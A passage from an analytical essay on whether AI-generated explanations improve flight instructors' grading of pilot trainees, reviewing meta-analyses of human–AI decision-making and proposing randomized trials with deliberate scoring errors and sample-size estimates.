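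Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23, −0.39 to −0.07). Journals appear to have favoured studies in which AI helped people, so the first figure may be too high.

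Combining people with the AI helped when the people were better than the AI (0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time and the AI 73 per cent, but together they reached 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the software. If so, experienced instructors should benefit more than the novices who usually take part in experiments.

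Explanations made no significant difference in this analysis. But the conditions with and without explanations could differ in other ways, such as the task, so this is an indirect test.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies in which people chose between two answers, and directly compared groups who saw only an AI prediction with separate groups who also saw an explanation.

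| Comparison | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Prediction and explanation, compared with no help | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| Prediction and explanation, compared with prediction alone | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |
| The same, only studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14) |
| The same, only studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 (0.11 to 0.45) |

A difference of 0.09 means the average person with an explanation does better than about 54 per cent of people without one. Most of the benefit came from the prediction, and the better studies found even less benefit from the explanation. Feature attributions, examples and counterfactuals did not differ significantly. Haag concludes that the fit between the explanation and the task probably matters more than the type of explanation. His analysis excludes studies that gave explanations only after a task to help people with the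 next one, so it does not show how well explanations work as teaching.

Explanations may help more when people find out whether they were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalyzed the 74 papers and found that only 10 included conditions with such feedback. They again compared people using AI with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The result was 0.30 with explanations and feedback (−0.18 to 0.48) and −0.31 with explanations but no feedback (−0.48 to −0.11). None of the experiments varied the feedback at random, so other differences between them could explain the gap. Berger and colleagues call for experiments that do randomize feedback.

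Instructors seldom receive feedback of this kind. If a trainee has an extra session and then passes, the instructor cannot tell whether the session was needed. A training organization could give its instructors practice recordings with answers, so they learn when the software makes mistakes.

### Over-reliance is not inevitable

Explanations can make people agree with software more often without helping them reject its wrong advice, as in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. Explanations that point people back to the evidence seem safer. In *Show me the evidence*, people checked factual claims with software that picked out relevant parts of a source and explained how they supported its verdict. They did not follow wrong verdicts more often than people who saw no explanations. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, which may describe the same experiment, reports no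 significant difference in over-reliance (p = 0.307). Some participants said that a mismatch between the explanation and the source helped them see how the software had reached its answer. Mismatches may be harder to notice in long sources, and a simulator session is much longer than a short article.

Chen and colleagues cite earlier research in which causal explanations helped people recognize when AI was wrong. People were also more likely to question a decision when a written explanation conflicted with a visual one. An instructor who reads "slow to delegate" beside a clip of the captain delegating promptly has good reason to reject the grade. The software would have to select the clip and the written explanation separately, or both might reflect the same mistake.

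### A trial for instructors

A trial should separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the score. This takes at least three groups of instructors, who watch the same recordings, grade them and choose what each trainee should do next.

| Group | What instructors see | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | The recording | Shows what instructors do alone |
| Score only | The recording and a proposed grade | Shows what the score adds |
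| Score with explanation | The recording, the grade and the reasons | Shows what the explanation adds to the score |

A fourth group could see the score with an irrelevant explanation, such as random clips. The hotel reviews show why this group is worth including.

Researchers should randomly assign each instructor to one group, because an instructor who has read several explanations may keep looking for the same faults after the explanations are removed. Every instructor should first grade some recordings without AI so that the researchers can account for how strictly each one grades. The instructors would then learn how the software behaves from several practice recordings with answers. The researchers should publish their planned analysis in advance and report how well the software performs alone.

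The trial must include deliberate scoring errors to measure over-reliance. These errors should include grades that are too harsh, grades that are too generous, and correct grades with the wrong reason. An instructor who accepts a correct grade with the wrong reason could still choose the wrong exercise. The software should explain wrong scores in the same way as correct ones, because weaker explanations would make the errors too easy to spot.

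The effect of an explanation on instructors' decisions depends partly on how many of the scores are wrong. Suppose the explanation raises acceptance of correct scores from 80 to 86 per cent and acceptance of wrong scores from 50 to 62 per cent. If half of the scores in the trial are wrong, the share of correct decisions falls by 3 percentage points. If only one score in ten is wrong in everyday use, it rises by 4.2 points. Researchers should therefore report results for correct and wrong scores separately, then calculate the overall effect using the software's actual error rate. This calculation is still approximate, because instructors may become less careful when mistakes are rare.

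The main outcome should be the utility of the instructor's choice rather than its accuracy, because accuracy treats an unnecessary session and a missed need as equally bad. The researchers should also record how long each decision takes, because an explanation that saves ten minutes per session may be worth having even if it does not improve the decision.

The biggest practical obstacle is the number of instructors needed. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of $d$ standard deviations, a simple comparison of two groups needs about $15.7/d^2$ instructors in each. For Haag's average of 0.09, this is more than 1,900 per group. With 63 per group, a trial could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.5. Adjusting for each instructor's unaided grades would reduce the number needed, but probably not to a number one airline could supply. A small trial that finds no difference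 would therefore not show that explanations are useless.

### Following the trainees

Recordings cannot show whether trainees improve, so a second trial should follow real trainees. Instructors would again be randomly assigned to groups, and assessors who do not know the group assignments would grade the same competencies in the next module. The software's own score should not be the main outcome, for the reason the surgical trials showed. Each group also needs many instructors so that one unusually good teacher cannot determine the result.

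This trial must not include deliberately wrong scores, because they could hold back a capable trainee or let an unsafe pilot into line operations. Enough wrong scores will probably occur naturally, and an independent panel could identify them afterwards.

Another difficulty is that a pass after extra training does not show whether the trainee needed it. To find out, the researchers could randomly choose which borderline trainees receive an extra exercise. For airline pilots, this might be acceptable after a single grade of 2, but not after a 1.

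### When people decide what the right answer is

One objection to this approach is that nobody can measure competence directly. Guo and colleagues need a true state to score each decision against, and *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive…* covers only questions with a factual answer, such as whether someone will repay a loan. Whether a captain manages her workload well is a matter of judgement, and instructors often disagree about it.

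Medicine has a similar problem. In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, the state is whether a patient has heart disease, which they determine from two blood tests. But people chose the tests and their age-dependent cut-off values. A measurable state can still depend on human judgement, although the result of a blood test doesn't depend on who is on duty.

Researchers could use a later event as the state for a trainee, such as whether she passes her next check. That suits a forecast, but an instructor grades the check too, and training in between may change the result. Researchers could instead ask a narrower question that assessors can answer from the recording, such as whether the captain returned to the checklist within a minute. Assessors would rarely disagree about that, but a trial with this outcome would show only whether explanations help instructors notice events, not whether they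 help with the harder task of judging how serious the events were.

The best reference for a grade is probably a panel of experienced assessors who judge the recording independently, without seeing the automated score. Researchers can treat the share of the panel who think a trainee needs an extra session as the probability that he does, without settling on a single correct answer. If the share is 60 per cent, the utilities above give the session an expected utility of 0.84 and no session 0.40, so the instructor's choice matters a great deal. If it is 25 per cent, the values are 0.70 and 0.75, so the instructor loses little by choosing either, and researchers learn hardly anything about the explanation from that recording.

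A panel's disagreement is only a rough guide to the true probability, because all its members may be too lenient. If the developers trained the software on the same panel's grades, its explanations will tend to bring instructors closer to that panel, whether or not the panel is right. The researchers should use assessors whose grades were not in the training data and repeat the analysis with later check results. If the explanation improves decisions by both standards, the panel's leniency is unlikely to be the reason. If it brings instructors closer to the panel but more of their trainees fail later checks, the training organization should question the panel's standard before buying the software.
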